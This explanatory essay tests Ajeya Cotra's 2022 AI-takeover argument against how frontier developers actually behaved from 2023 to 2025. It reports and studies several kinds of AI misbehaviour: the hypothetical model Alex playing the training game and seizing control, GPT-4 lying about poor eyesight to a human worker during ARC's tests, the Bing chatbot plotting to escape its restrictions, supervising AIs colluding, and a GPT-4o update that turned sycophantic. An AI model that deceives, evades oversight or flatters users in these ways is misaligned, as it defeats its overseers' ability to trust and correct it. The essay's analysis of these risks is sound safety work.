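# Whether AI developers really race for frontier capability with only naive safety efforts

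## What did the 2022 argument assume about AI developers?

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some people who study the dangers of advanced AI expect these companies to slow down once their models become dangerous. Others expect competition to keep them going, with safety work that addresses everyday faults (insults, errors, bad advice) but not the larger danger of takeover, in which AI systems permanently seize control from humans, by force or otherwise.

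In July 2022 Ajeya Cotra published *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. She was then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that funds work on AI safety. She argued that if AI companies race ahead with their existing training methods and take only ordinary precautions, AI takeover is the likely result. Her conclusion depends on premises about what the companies will do, which can be checked against what they have done since.

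### Magma, Alex and human feedback on diverse tasks

Cotra wrote about transformative AI, meaning AI that could automate research and so speed up science and technology enough to change the world radically. She thought it could plausibly arrive within 15 to 30 years, and saw a more than 5% chance of it arriving within ten. The most direct route she could imagine, which she named human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), needed very few new techniques. In HFDT, a developer uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, to train one large neural network on many hard tasks at once, from programming to forecasting. The rewards are based on human judgement and other measures of performance, such as whether a program runs.

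The 2022 argument illustrates its consequences with an invented company, Magma, and its model, Alex. Magma wants Alex to do whatever a human scientist can do from a desk: look things up, write email, use design software, write code and train other models. It first trains Alex to predict what comes next in large collections of text and video, then to imitate what a person at a computer would do, and then puts it through a long stage of reinforcement learning. For a mathematical puzzle, Alex's reward depends on how quickly it answers and how close the answer is to correct. For software, it depends on speed, bugs and what reviewers think of the style. For business advice, evaluators judge how sensible an idea sounds and perhaps also how well it works when somebody acts on it. Sometimes the evaluators simply adopt an automatic score, but human opinion still decides what counts as good work.

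By 2022, developers had already used next-word prediction to build GPT-3, imitation to begin training game-playing systems, and human feedback to teach models to follow instructions. Cotra therefore called the recipe "baseline" HFDT. Alex differed from these earlier systems in its size and in the difficulty and variety of its tasks.

Once Alex passes its tests, Magma connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to the internet and has them do research. Their discoveries pay for more hardware and improve the training of later copies, so the copies multiply and Magma's staff can no longer follow what they do. Alex takes over at this stage of the story, when seizing control becomes the surest way to secure its reward or pursue whatever other goal it learned in training.

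Cotra thought this exact sequence very unlikely. She expected slower progress, more specialised models, and no clear division between deploying today's model and training tomorrow's. But she thought a more realistic story would lead to the same conclusion unless it changed one of three assumptions. This strong claim makes the argument depend mostly on those assumptions.

### The three assumptions

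The racing forward assumption is that AI companies "aggressively attempt to train the most powerful and world-changing models that they can" and do not pause before those models could, if so inclined, defeat all of humanity.

Under the "HFDT scales far" assumption, which is about technology, developers who use HFDT to train larger and larger models on more and harder tasks will eventually produce models that can advance frontier science without human help and keep becoming more powerful after that. Developers would need to change only the size of the model and the kind of task, not their overall strategy.

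The naive safety effort assumption is that companies put substantial effort into making their models behave safely in day-to-day situations, but are not especially vigilant about an AI takeover and take only the simplest, most obvious precautions against one.

Cotra argued that takeover is more likely than not if all three assumptions hold, though she said she was not confident even in this conditional claim. Because Magma races, it deliberately cultivates Alex's ability to make creative long-range plans, keeps adding capability until Alex is dangerous, and does not call a halt after deployment. Because HFDT scales far, those efforts succeed. Because Magma's safety effort is naive, its only safeguard against a takeover attempt is training and testing Alex's visible conduct.

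Evidence about developers therefore bears on whether Cotra's argument applies to the actual world, which is a narrower question than whether takeover is coming. If every frontier developer turned out to be cautious, her inference could still be sound, but it wouldn't describe the actual world. Even if developers fitted her description perfectly, takeover might never come, because HFDT might stall short of transformative AI or she might be wrong about what such training produces.

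### Behavioural safety and its limits

Magma pursues behavioural safety, meaning a model that acts acceptably in every situation its developers observe or test. This effort is called "naive", but it is not careless. Magma wants Alex not to lie, steal, break the law or promote hatred, and its leadership will not deploy Alex until it meets acceptable standards.

In the workflow Cotra described, evaluators give Alex positive rewards for ethical and helpful conduct and negative ones for harm or deceit, while researchers monitor its training. If the researchers notice that Alex answers a certain kind of question deceptively, they can add questions that many people would answer deceptively and penalise Alex whenever it gives a deceptive answer. They can also widen the training material until it probably covers the fault without singling it out, or change the reward, for instance by telling evaluators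 to punish deception more heavily. They then retrain Alex and test it on held-out opportunities to misbehave to see whether the fault has gone, and they keep watching in case it returns.

This was broadly how companies already made their commercial products safer. Cotra's baseline measures for Magma also included hiring more thoughtful evaluators, writing clearer instructions (such as "do not cheat" instead of just "win"), requiring Alex to justify its choices, and creating artificial temptations and punishing Alex for giving in. She expected these measures to mostly eliminate prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm and accidental deletion of a company's code, until Magma's researchers could devise no test on which Alex behaved badly. A company that cared a great deal about safety in general, but wasn't particularly worried about an uprising, would probably feel that deploying Alex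 was responsible.

Cotra argued that a record of good behaviour cannot show whether a model shares its developers' aims, because a model might instead behave well because it understands how they judge it, which she called playing the training game. The two kinds of model look alike on every test the developers can score correctly, and the one playing the game earns more reward where human judges are mistaken. Her example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s, which would gain reward by keeping quiet about heliocentrism. Better evaluators or more artificial temptations would change which behaviour earns reward without removing the incentive to play the game. In an appendix to *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra imagines Alex finding a security flaw through knowledge of hardware that no Magma engineer has, so Alex could be fairly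 sure that nobody had planted it as a trap. In the comments, she added that her claim was about which behaviour training favours, and that she had no firm view on whether such a model would want reward for its own sake. Some commenters doubted that training would favour playing the game at all.

If Magma caught Alex planning violence or getting around the company's security, its easiest response would be to apply the usual workflow again, and Cotra assumed it would do so. Magma would give a large negative reward, search past records for similar acts, and create new training situations in which Alex might repeat them. Detectable misbehaviour would fall sharply, but Alex might learn to avoid only what humans could later discover and punish, so the response would tend to select for patience. Magma could also shut Alex down, but Cotra thought competition would make this a very large sacrifice,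 since a less scrupulous rival might soon deploy a similar system. In the separately published *Appendices* to her post, she expected takeover eventually even if developers test for unintended behaviour and adjust their training to remove it. She thought that if humanity avoided takeover, it would be because people had become worried enough to switch to another strategy.

### How far Cotra believed her own premises

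Cotra adopted the premises about developers as a starting point, "not because I believe they are true". In her experience, conversations about the chance of takeover kept turning to how people would respond to warning signs, or whether anybody would build such dangerous systems in the first place. She set those questions aside to see what would happen without special precautions, and so what special precautions would have to achieve. The following month, her manager, Holden Karnofsky, published *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), which set out the strategies available for alignment (making a model's aims and conduct match what its developers and users intend), on background assumptions that matched hers.

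Anyone who calls the premises a strawman needs to address that disclaimer and the text around it. Cotra wrote that many safety researchers were hoping or planning for developers to push ahead until they reached a dangerous zone, then pause and take more care. She was "substantially less optimistic". If enormously powerful systems were possible, she expected somebody, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race for them, and everyone else to feel at least some pressure to get there first. She allowed that the world might coordinate on more caution after a lot of preparation and with some agreement about the risks.

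Her doubts about racing extended to the naive safety effort assumption. She thought it could turn out to be "effectively accurate" if the racing forward assumption was accurate, because the least cautious actors would be in front. On this reading, the assumption only has to describe whoever gets to the most powerful systems first, which is a much easier condition to meet than describing the typical company.

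She also gave a commercial reason for taking the premises seriously. Behavioural safety fixes faults that would make a product unsellable or politically intolerable, so companies have an incentive to work on it. They have no separate commercial incentive to protect against a dangerous model that passes every test. As far as she could tell, many researchers and executives did not think takeover especially likely, or thought the usual methods would prevent it. But she reported that a number of researchers she knew, some of them inside companies aiming at transformative AI, found her argument persuasive and were working on safer ways to train. So the assumption was already untrue of some individuals when she wrote, though this doesn't settle whether it was true of the organisations that employed them.

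In the comments below *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, Cotra put her personal probability of "doom" from AI at something like 25%, which gives a rough upper bound on her confidence in the three assumptions. If takeover is more likely than not when all three hold, then the probability that they all hold must be below one half, because otherwise those worlds alone would bring the total risk above 25%. The bound is loose, since the figure was offhand and she did not define "doom". It also applies to all three assumptions together, so it doesn't show how likely she thought the two about developers were. Still, it is consistent with her statement that she was not predicting the premises, and with a good deal of worry about them.

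Magma had no plan against AI takeover beyond the obvious safety measures. Three years later, she described companies that did have a plan, but she was unsure whether competition would let them carry it out. In an interview dated 20 October 2025, she told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had stated safety plans that relied increasingly on AI systems to make later ones safe. She was fairly optimistic about this approach, but thought that if it failed, the most likely reason would be that the companies never moved much AI labour from making models more capable to making them safe. Their plans gave no figures, and they would be under heavy pressure from competitors. She guessed that a company with the equivalent of 100,000 very able people might put only 100 on safety. She hoped for a pause just before AI systems began rapidly improving their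 successors, and would have preferred the transition to take ten years or more instead of one.

### Six claims that evidence can test

The two assumptions about developers combine several claims. Some could be true while others are false, so it helps to number them separately.

1. Developers aim for maximum capability. Magma does not settle for a fairly powerful model, or for one that excels in a narrow field. What real companies train and release, and how they explain their delays, bears on this directly.

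2. Developers will not pause before they have models capable of takeover. This is the part of the racing forward assumption that worried Cotra most, and it is the hardest to test.

3. Developers make real efforts on everyday safety. Cotra granted this from the start. A company that points to its work on hate speech or self-harm is confirming her description of it.

4. Developers are not especially vigilant about takeover. Vigilance is a matter of attention: whether a company looks for signs that a model is deceiving it, whom it puts in charge of looking, and what it would regard as alarming.

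5. Developers use only basic and obvious measures against takeover. A company could worry constantly and still own no better tools than feedback and testing, in which case claim 4 would be false and claim 5 true. Cotra drew her line at techniques that had already helped to train leading models, which put feedback on a model's internal computation, for instance, on the far side of it. Since yesterday's research can become today's routine, a fair test has to ask what a technique can detect or prevent, as well as whether it was new in 2022.

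6. Developers answer warning signs by training the visible behaviour away. This comes from Cotra's story about Magma and is not part of the wording of her assumptions. The contrary evidence would be a developer that stopped, looked for the cause and changed how it trains or uses its models.

Claim 2 needs more care than the others because it concerns a point that no developer is known to have reached. Companies' current behavior is only indirect evidence of what they would do there. A company that halts training over a lesser danger shows that it can halt when it finds the losses acceptable, but stopping just short of transformative AI could mean giving up far more. A company that has never halted can reply, perhaps correctly, that its models are nowhere near able to defeat humanity.

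The point would also be hard to recognise, so a developer could sincerely intend to stop there and pass it without knowing. In the 2025 interview, which Wiblin excerpts, Cotra said that she would not feel confident a model could take over the world even if it scored 100% on all the benchmarks then in use. Researchers replace benchmarks with harder ones once models reach top scores, and she doubted that scores alone would ever lead anyone to sound the alarm. She preferred to watch for a company noticing that its own research had sped up, a signal she called clear but very late. Cotra had similarly observed in 2022 that by the time the evidence was beyond dispute, a takeover attempt might be months away.

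## Is the assumption a strawman?

A strawman is a weak or invented position that someone attacks in place of the one people actually hold. Critics could call Cotra's premises about developers a strawman for two reasons. They could say that she refutes an idea nobody serious holds, that ordinary safety work would prevent a takeover. They could also say that, whatever people believe, no real company would behave like Magma. The direct evidence on the first complaint mostly favours Cotra. Her post cannot settle the second, because she wasn't trying to predict how companies would behave.

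### What readers objected to in 2022

Readers who commented on Cotra's argument came close to making both complaints, though they didn't use the word "strawman". On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, the longest dispute was about the technology. A doctoral student in machine learning at Cambridge saw approximately zero chance that baseline HFDT would automate all scientific research, and thought most researchers in the field agreed. The student argued that such a system would have to come up with hypotheses and choose worthwhile experiments, work in which people find it hard to give good feedback, rewards are rare, and a single attempt can last a very long time. The student called the rest of the post well reasoned, but only for readers who accepted its starting assumptions.

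A reader who worked at OpenAI replied that they had never, to their knowledge, met a machine-learning researcher with that view, though they admitted that working at OpenAI made them less likely to meet one. The student answered that a company which had bet heavily on one approach would naturally attract people who believed in it. This exchange is about the assumption that HFDT scales far, not Cotra's picture of developers, but it does bear on the complaint about belief. If opinion inside the companies differs from opinion in universities, it is the better guide to what developers will try to build.

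The comments most relevant to how developers behave did not accuse Cotra of making them look too reckless. One EA Forum reader thought she had made too little use of the racing forward assumption. This reader argued that companies would race to build the first system instead of the best one only if they expected a large advantage from being first, and that this expectation is some evidence that the advantage is real. On LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, another reader complained that Cotra said "many, many times" that she did not consider the naive safety effort realistic, when once or twice would have been enough for that audience.

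### Who thought ordinary safety work would suffice?

By Cotra's account, many researchers were not worried about takeover. They expected to prevent it the way they dealt with other safety problems, by training models out of behaviour that human assessors disliked and counting better behaviour as progress. She had also spoken to at least a few researchers who thought Magma's route to transformative AI was much more likely than she did, and the danger much smaller. She addressed her argument to people like these, who accepted the recipe and were not alarmed by it.

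These are reports of private conversations, with no names or numbers, so they cannot show how common the view was. The appendices to her post do quote one named person, the robotics researcher Eric Jang. He had been impressed by how well large models generalised and wanted people to take "simple, borderline-naive ideas more seriously", including just asking an AI to be nice.

The view persisted. Windows on Theory's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) begins its list with the statement that AI safety "will not be solved on its own". The author, a researcher writing for himself and not his employer, chose statements he considered important and not widely agreed upon, and he expected some readers to find each of them obviously false. This is one person's impression of his field, not a survey, but someone working on these questions still thought the point needed defending two and a half years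 after Cotra's post. The complaint that she attacked a position nobody held is wrong.

### The case that no developer behaves like Magma

The complaint about conduct is better supported. Real developers employ people who have the worry that Magma's leadership lacks, as Cotra herself said. These people can argue inside the company, design safer training methods, refuse to take part in a project, or resign and explain why. A critic can fairly say that a company that employs hundreds of them differs from Magma.

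Cotra deliberately left conduct out, so the presence of worried employees does not contradict her argument. It shows that the companies hired worried people, but not how much difference they made. Some critics within the safety community make a harsher point. They complain that effective altruists supplied early money and staff to two of the leading AI companies, which would mean that concern about takeover helped start the race.

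Worried employees may also have pushed for less than one would expect. *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay from AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, complains that people in AI safety usually answered the idea of slowing down with "of course not" and then avoided the subject. It acknowledges that others in a large community might have had different experiences. If the description is roughly right, employees who feared a takeover would mostly have tried to change how companies trained their models, not how fast. That would be evidence against the assumption of naive safety effort but not against the assumption of racing forward.

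Critics can also argue that companies would abandon naive safety methods after seeing them fail. Some safety researchers expect AI to improve gradually, so models would misbehave in small, correctable ways long before any of them could do something irreversible. If the danger is real, they argue, evidence of it will accumulate and people will take it seriously.

Cotra replies that the evidence would look the same for a long time whether safety research was working or models were learning to anticipate the tests. In both cases, researchers would find unintended behaviour, train it out, and over the years stop finding any. Nobody can safely check which is happening by giving a model a real opportunity to defeat civilisation, and a capable model might recognise a fake one. By 2022 researchers already had many examples of models that earned reward in ways nobody intended. People who feared a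 takeover found these examples worrying, while others pointed out that the faults were mostly harmless and that ordinary retraining removed them. Because the evidence would stay ambiguous, Cotra expected this disagreement to continue.

She added that people would have strong reasons to interpret ambiguous evidence optimistically. Models that behaved well in daily use could help cure diseases and reduce carbon emissions, and a country or company in the lead might gain a large economic or military advantage. As AI sped up research, people would also have less time to make each decision. Refusing to deploy a model in those conditions might take unmistakable evidence, which might never come. Others object more simply that relying on warning signs fails if even one developer ignores them.

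If, as she replies, a long record of good behaviour is no evidence against the danger, then no amount of good behaviour can refute her, and a sceptic has reason to find that suspicious. It is easier to judge what a company does after catching a model in serious misbehaviour. Outsiders can often tell whether it trains the behaviour away, as Magma would, or does something else. The argument about warning signs can therefore be used to test developers, even where it can't be used to test models.

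Critics also question why a growing business would neglect safety, since customers do not want dangerous products and governments can punish companies that sell them. If models became visibly powerful, customers and governments would presumably demand more than the basic measures.

Cotra accepted most of this and drew the opposite conclusion. She expected behavioural safety to solve the problems that customers and politicians care about, such as prejudiced speech, encouragement of self-harm and deleted code. Demand from buyers would therefore push a company to make its model pass every visible test, but give it little reason to go further. She also thought that governments might join the race. If an authoritarian government, for example, tried to build enormously powerful systems, everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first. Her reply is weaker if a government looks past visible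 behaviour and requires outside inspection or a halt, which she allowed might happen after much preparation and some agreement about the risks. Other sources are needed to establish whether any government has required this.

### Karnofsky's careful Magma

Cotra apparently did not mean Magma as a portrait of real companies, because her manager, Karnofsky, still needed to describe a better one the following month. He kept the name and the training recipe but changed the company's circumstances and motives. His Magma wants to avoid a takeover and has good reason to think that it can develop transformative AI within a year. It has between six months and two years to arrange special measures before there is much chance that someone else will deploy such a system.

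He called this method nearcasting, which means answering strategic questions as if transformative AI will arrive soon in a world otherwise like the present one. On his blog, Cold Takes, he compared it to asking where a ship is pointed before asking where it will end up. He noted that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims differ from those its developers intended, ran from about 1% to about 99%. He did not find this surprising, because any estimate depends on guesses about how far safety research will have come and how seriously people will take the danger. Much of the disagreement about the risk is therefore about the conduct that Cotra had set aside.

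Karnofsky's version removes the naive safety effort assumption but only weakens the racing forward assumption, because his Magma still intends to build the system and has competitors close behind. Its lead over them is a fixed amount of time.

He still thought the outcome could go either way, partly because Magma's lead is limited. Magma faces danger both from its own models and from a rival that may deploy something less safe. If it spends a month making its own model safer, the rival has that month to catch up, and if it stops altogether, it may only leave the decision to someone less careful. Cotra had already pointed to this conflict in a footnote and left the problem of balancing the two dangers to him.

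Another reason is that nobody had shown that the available methods would work on systems more capable than their overseers. Karnofsky explained why each method might succeed or fail. For example, Magma would need AI systems to help supervise other AI systems, and the supervisors might cooperate with the systems they were meant to watch. He concluded that the risk was serious and that taking it more seriously would probably reduce it, but not that a careful company would be safe.

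Some readers who worked through his scenario were less hopeful. They used invented numbers to show that extra care can more than double the chance of success and still leave failure likely. In their example, a careful company has a 10% chance of producing a well-aligned system and a less careful rival has a 4% chance. A perfectly accurate test of the careful company's system would give a bad result nine times in ten. After a bad result, the company should, by its own standards, prefer that the rival's system go ahead.

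### The objection that care would not be enough

Other critics think Cotra's premises are too generous to developers. In their view, even a careful effort would probably fail, so the argument does not need a naive company. Cotra described one such view in her October 2025 interview with Wiblin, attributing it to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned for many years that advanced AI could cause human extinction. In that view, developers move rather suddenly, at some unpredictable point, from systems like GPT-5 to systems so much smarter than people that humans are like mice or ants in comparison.

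In *The Problem*, its 2025 introduction to the subject, MIRI argued that computers usually spend little time at human level once somebody has automated a task. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero learned the game from scratch, without seeing any human games, and far surpassed every human player in three days. If AI research goes the same way, a careful company that planned to pause at roughly human ability, or to use human-level systems for safety work, may have almost no time to do so.

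Go is a favourable case for this argument. The rules are fixed, and a program can tell for itself whether it has won, so it can practise against itself millions of times. Much scientific research has no such clear measure of success. Some readers of *The Problem* replied that if AI improves in small steps, there may be a long period in which AI systems do better by compromising with people than by trying to overpower them. Another reader thought MIRI exaggerated a point that other safety researchers disputed, but still put the chance of a takeover at about 35%.

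Another reason for doubt is that AI labour may speed up capability work more than safety work, even without a sudden jump and even in a company that divides the labour evenly and intends to keep its promises. People who make models more capable can usually see whether a change worked and try again if it didn't. People who work on alignment often have to rely on human judgement, which can be mistaken, and a serious failure with a powerful system might leave no second attempt.

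If these critics are right, a developer could refute the naive safety effort assumption without making the world much safer. But their argument still depends on the racing forward assumption, because somebody has to build the dangerous system, and the argument would not apply to a company that really did stop beforehand. So whether developers would stop matters to both Cotra's argument and the harsher one, but the quality of their safety work matters mainly to Cotra's.

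### A plan without a figure

In the 2025 interview, Wiblin acknowledged that the companies' plan to use AI to make AI safe sounds circular. Cotra did not dismiss the plan. She pointed out that cars helped criminals but the police got them too, and that computers made it possible both to hack and to detect hacking automatically. She imagined early AI systems helping people control the next generation, which would help control the one after that.

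She worried about whether companies would act in time and follow through. She thought the window before everything went "totally crazy" might last a year or two, or less. In that time, companies would have to move a lot of AI labour from improving AI to alignment, defence against biological and cyber attacks, and better collective decision-making. According to Wiblin's summary, no company had committed to moving a specific share.

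Without this figure, it is hard to hold a company to the plan or to credit it for following the plan. A developer that put half its AI labour into safety and one that put in a thousandth could both claim to have kept their promise. Outsiders would also struggle to tell when the critical period had begun. Cotra wanted companies to publish, every three months, the best benchmark scores of any of their models, including unreleased ones. She also wanted to know what share of the changes to a company's own code AI systems had mostly written and mostly reviewed, since a rising share would show that people were handing over more authority. Companies resist such disclosures to protect their competitive position, intellectual property and public image.

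Companies' public plans to deal with the danger partly support the strawman charge and partly weaken it. By late 2025, these plans had made it hard to maintain that developers pay the danger no special attention. But intending to act at the critical time is not the same as having measures against takeover in place.

### What the charge would have to show

The complaint about conduct succeeds only if it concerns what organisations do. Magma could have had safety teams, worried staff, published principles and work to reduce offensive output, and still fit Cotra's description.

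The best evidence against the racing forward assumption would be a developer giving up something valuable, such as months of its lead or a profitable release, because it feared losing control of a model. The reason matters because companies also delay releases when a product is unfinished or when they are short of computing power. A pause that rivals match, or that requires giving up little, is weaker evidence of what the company would do when the stakes are highest.

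A safety measure would be evidence against the naive safety effort assumption if it could distinguish a model that shares its developers' aims from one that only knows how they judge it, or if it would limit the damage when nobody could tell the difference. A developer's response to a serious warning sign would also be evidence against the assumption if it were something other than further training of the visible behaviour.

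One careful company is not enough on either point if a less careful one is ahead of it or close behind, because Cotra expected the least cautious developers to determine the conditions for everyone else. Her defenders, in turn, should accept costly restraint as evidence against her premises instead of dismissing each instance as too small. Because her premises describe what companies do as their models approach the ability to defeat humanity, companies' recent conduct with their most capable models should count for more than what they did with weaker ones.

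## How did developers weigh speed against safety from 2023 to 2025?

Anthropic has the strongest claim to commercially costly restraint in this period, although the episode began before 2023. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in March 2025, Amodei, the company's chief executive, said that just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Anthropic held back its first Claude model for roughly six months. He said the company wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was, or whether it wanted to be the one to start a race. Anthropic might otherwise have had the success that went to ChatGPT, and Amodei thought the wait had real commercial consequences.

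Holding back a product for fear of starting a race is the opposite of what the racing forward assumption describes. But the evidence for this episode is Amodei's own account, given more than two years later to an interviewer who had just said that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. He did not describe any tests the company ran during the delay. He spoke only of delaying a release, so Anthropic may have kept training better models throughout.

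A later delay at Anthropic lasted days. In mid-February 2025, according to a profile of Amodei in Bloomberg Businessweek, members of his safety team warned him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, due out within days, might help somebody make a biological weapon. Rivals were rushing out their own models, and Anthropic was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion. The team offered to go without sleep and finish testing in 72 hours, but Amodei told them to take longer because they would do a bad job that way. They worked with outside biosecurity specialists for almost a week and concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared. Anthropic released it slightly late, a delay Amodei called "painful".

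By then Anthropic had a written rule for such cases, its Responsible Scaling Policy. This is a frontier safety framework, a published policy that ties levels of dangerous capability to required safeguards. Anthropic's models had all stayed at AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2) or below. A model at ASL-3 could significantly help a person with basic technical knowledge make or use a biological weapon. If a model reached that level before the stronger safeguards were ready, Anthropic would have to weaken it, block some of its answers or not release it. Anthropic had acted on general unease in 2022, but in 2025 it was asking whether a model had crossed a specific threshold, and it could release the model once it concluded that the model had not.

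### GPT-4 and the Bing chatbot

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. On the web page that introduced it, *GPT‑4* (2023), OpenAI said it had spent six months making the model safer. By OpenAI's internal measurements, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for content OpenAI disallowed.

Over those months, OpenAI engaged more than 50 experts in fields from chemistry to law, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*, a document describing the model's risks and the tests OpenAI ran. Many of the experts probed the model for dangerous or offensive behaviour. OpenAI also let the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, test whether the model could copy itself to other computers, gather resources and avoid a shutdown. These tests went beyond everyday safety, since a model that tried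 to take over would need such skills. In one exercise, the model needed a person to solve an online puzzle designed to keep out robots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have poor eyesight.

ARC found the versions it tried ineffective at copying themselves. But it never had the launch version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better, and it could not give the model extra training on the task. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the launch version and do its own extra training before anyone could reliably judge that version, but released it without waiting. OpenAI's own staff ran their adversarial tests of the launch version on 10 March 2023, four days before the release, though they had tested several similar versions earlier.

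OpenAI also wrote that it feared racing would lower safety standards and shorten the time available to prepare, and gave this as one reason for the six months of work. It then hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different ways of releasing GPT-4 would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that a further six months' delay would slow it, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI released the model in March without the further delay. It called this kind of forecasting experimental, and it had learned from earlier releases that keeping quiet did not help much when a new ability was easy to use. Two years later, journalists compared OpenAI's shorter testing periods with the six months spent on GPT-4.

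Members of the public were using GPT-4 before OpenAI released it. Microsoft, OpenAI's partner and investor, had worked with the model for months (Microsoft, 2023), and in February 2023 it added a GPT-4 chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot argued with early users, plotted to escape its restrictions and urged a *New York Times* columnist to leave his marriage, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing*. The article also cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had advised Microsoft not to hurry the model into Bing without further training. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources, according to Neowin, so the warning is less certain than the chatbot's behaviour, which many people saw for themselves.

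Microsoft said it needed the public to find the chatbot's faults. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president: "You have to get it out and test it with people." A little over a week after the launch, Microsoft said in *The new Bing & Edge* that it was testing the chatbot with selected people in more than 169 countries. GeekWire reported that the company had found that problems tended to arise in conversations of 15 or more questions, and that people were using the chatbot for entertainment in ways it hadn't fully envisioned. In a follow-up post, Microsoft announced limits of five exchanges per conversation and 50 per day.

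When Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved badly in long conversations in February 2023, Microsoft limited their length and left the product running. This was quicker than training the behaviour away, as Magma, the hypothetical company in "Without specific countermeasures", would have done. Microsoft later raised the limits, and in May it still said that learning from the public preview had been critical to the product's success. By 2025 developers were releasing new versions more cautiously. OpenAI, for instance, was trying new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users before giving them to everyone, but developers were still learning about faults from the public.

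### Testing in weeks and days

In spring 2024 OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-4o, a model that handled speech and images as well as text. This was the first big chance to apply the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's frontier safety framework. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that members of the safety team had felt pressure to hurry the tests to meet a May launch date, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." Before the tests began, OpenAI's leaders had invited staff to a launch party.

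A member of OpenAI's preparedness team agreed that the evaluations took place in a single week and that the timing was "squeezed", but thought a week was enough. A spokesperson said that the company had not cut corners and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. In October, Fortune (2024) reported that testing took nine days, also citing unnamed sources. Either period was far shorter than GPT-4's.

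The preparedness team had expected the problem. In April its representative agreed a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested. The team also rehearsed the process, placed human evaluators in several cities and warned the internal group that reviewed its results to expect little time. These were sensible precautions, and OpenAI would not have paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for the results if it did not care about them. But under the plan, OpenAI would have launched a version of GPT-4o in May even if the results were bad.

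OpenAI published its full safety account of GPT-4o three months after the launch. The *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August, set out the framework's two limits. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. OpenAI said it also had more than 70 outside experts assess GPT-4o. That was more than for GPT-4, so by at least one measure the testing had grown even though there was less time for it.

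The preparedness team had concluded "Let's not do it again", and OpenAI promised more time for testing in future. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that testers had even less time. It cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Some testers had less than a week with new models, and one called this "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The *Financial Times*'s main example was o3, a model that works through problems step by step before it answers. The testers said OpenAI was hurrying to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI.

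They also complained about what OpenAI tested. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised to check whether extra training on dangerous material could make its models useful for biological weapons, but had done so only for older, weaker models. It also sometimes tested only checkpoints, which are intermediate versions, and not the model it released. A former member of its technical staff called this bad practice.

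OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were almost identical to the final models, and that automated tests had sped up the work. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, thought the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the *Financial Times* report, a spokesperson pointed to the updated Preparedness Framework.

Comparing OpenAI's six months with GPT-4 to the few days some testers had with a new model is somewhat misleading, because the six months included safety research and repeated changes to the model. Testing an unfinished version wasn't new, since ARC had done it in 2022, and automation can shorten a test without weakening it. But automation does not explain why OpenAI left its more capable models out of the most demanding biological tests. That complaint is more serious than the one about the shorter schedule,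 and OpenAI's only answer was that no standard required such tests and that it was open about its methods.

Other developers released models before publishing their safety documents. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, calling it experimental, and published a model card, similar to a system card, about three weeks later. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one the following month. Late documents don't prove that the tests were late, and Google said it had done its testing, but customers and outside researchers could not check that in the first weeks after release. Both companies did eventually publish, so by late 2025 people at least expected developers to explain their safety work, though not before launch.

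### How a flattering model reached everyone

The best-documented decision of these years was OpenAI's release of a small update to GPT-4o, because OpenAI itself described what went wrong. The update, which OpenAI completed on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. Besides flattering them, it endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

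OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the model's flattery to its training. OpenAI updates the model by showing it examples of good answers and then using reinforcement learning, with several reward signals that judge, for example, whether an answer is correct, safe and pleasing to users. The April update combined several changes that OpenAI had tested separately and found beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal rewarded agreement, because people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

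Before the release, OpenAI ran offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of questions, and the results generally looked good. It then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with those of people using the old one. The users with the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who chat with each new model to get a feel for it, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the testers' worries were mostly about tone and style, and none explicitly named sycophancy.

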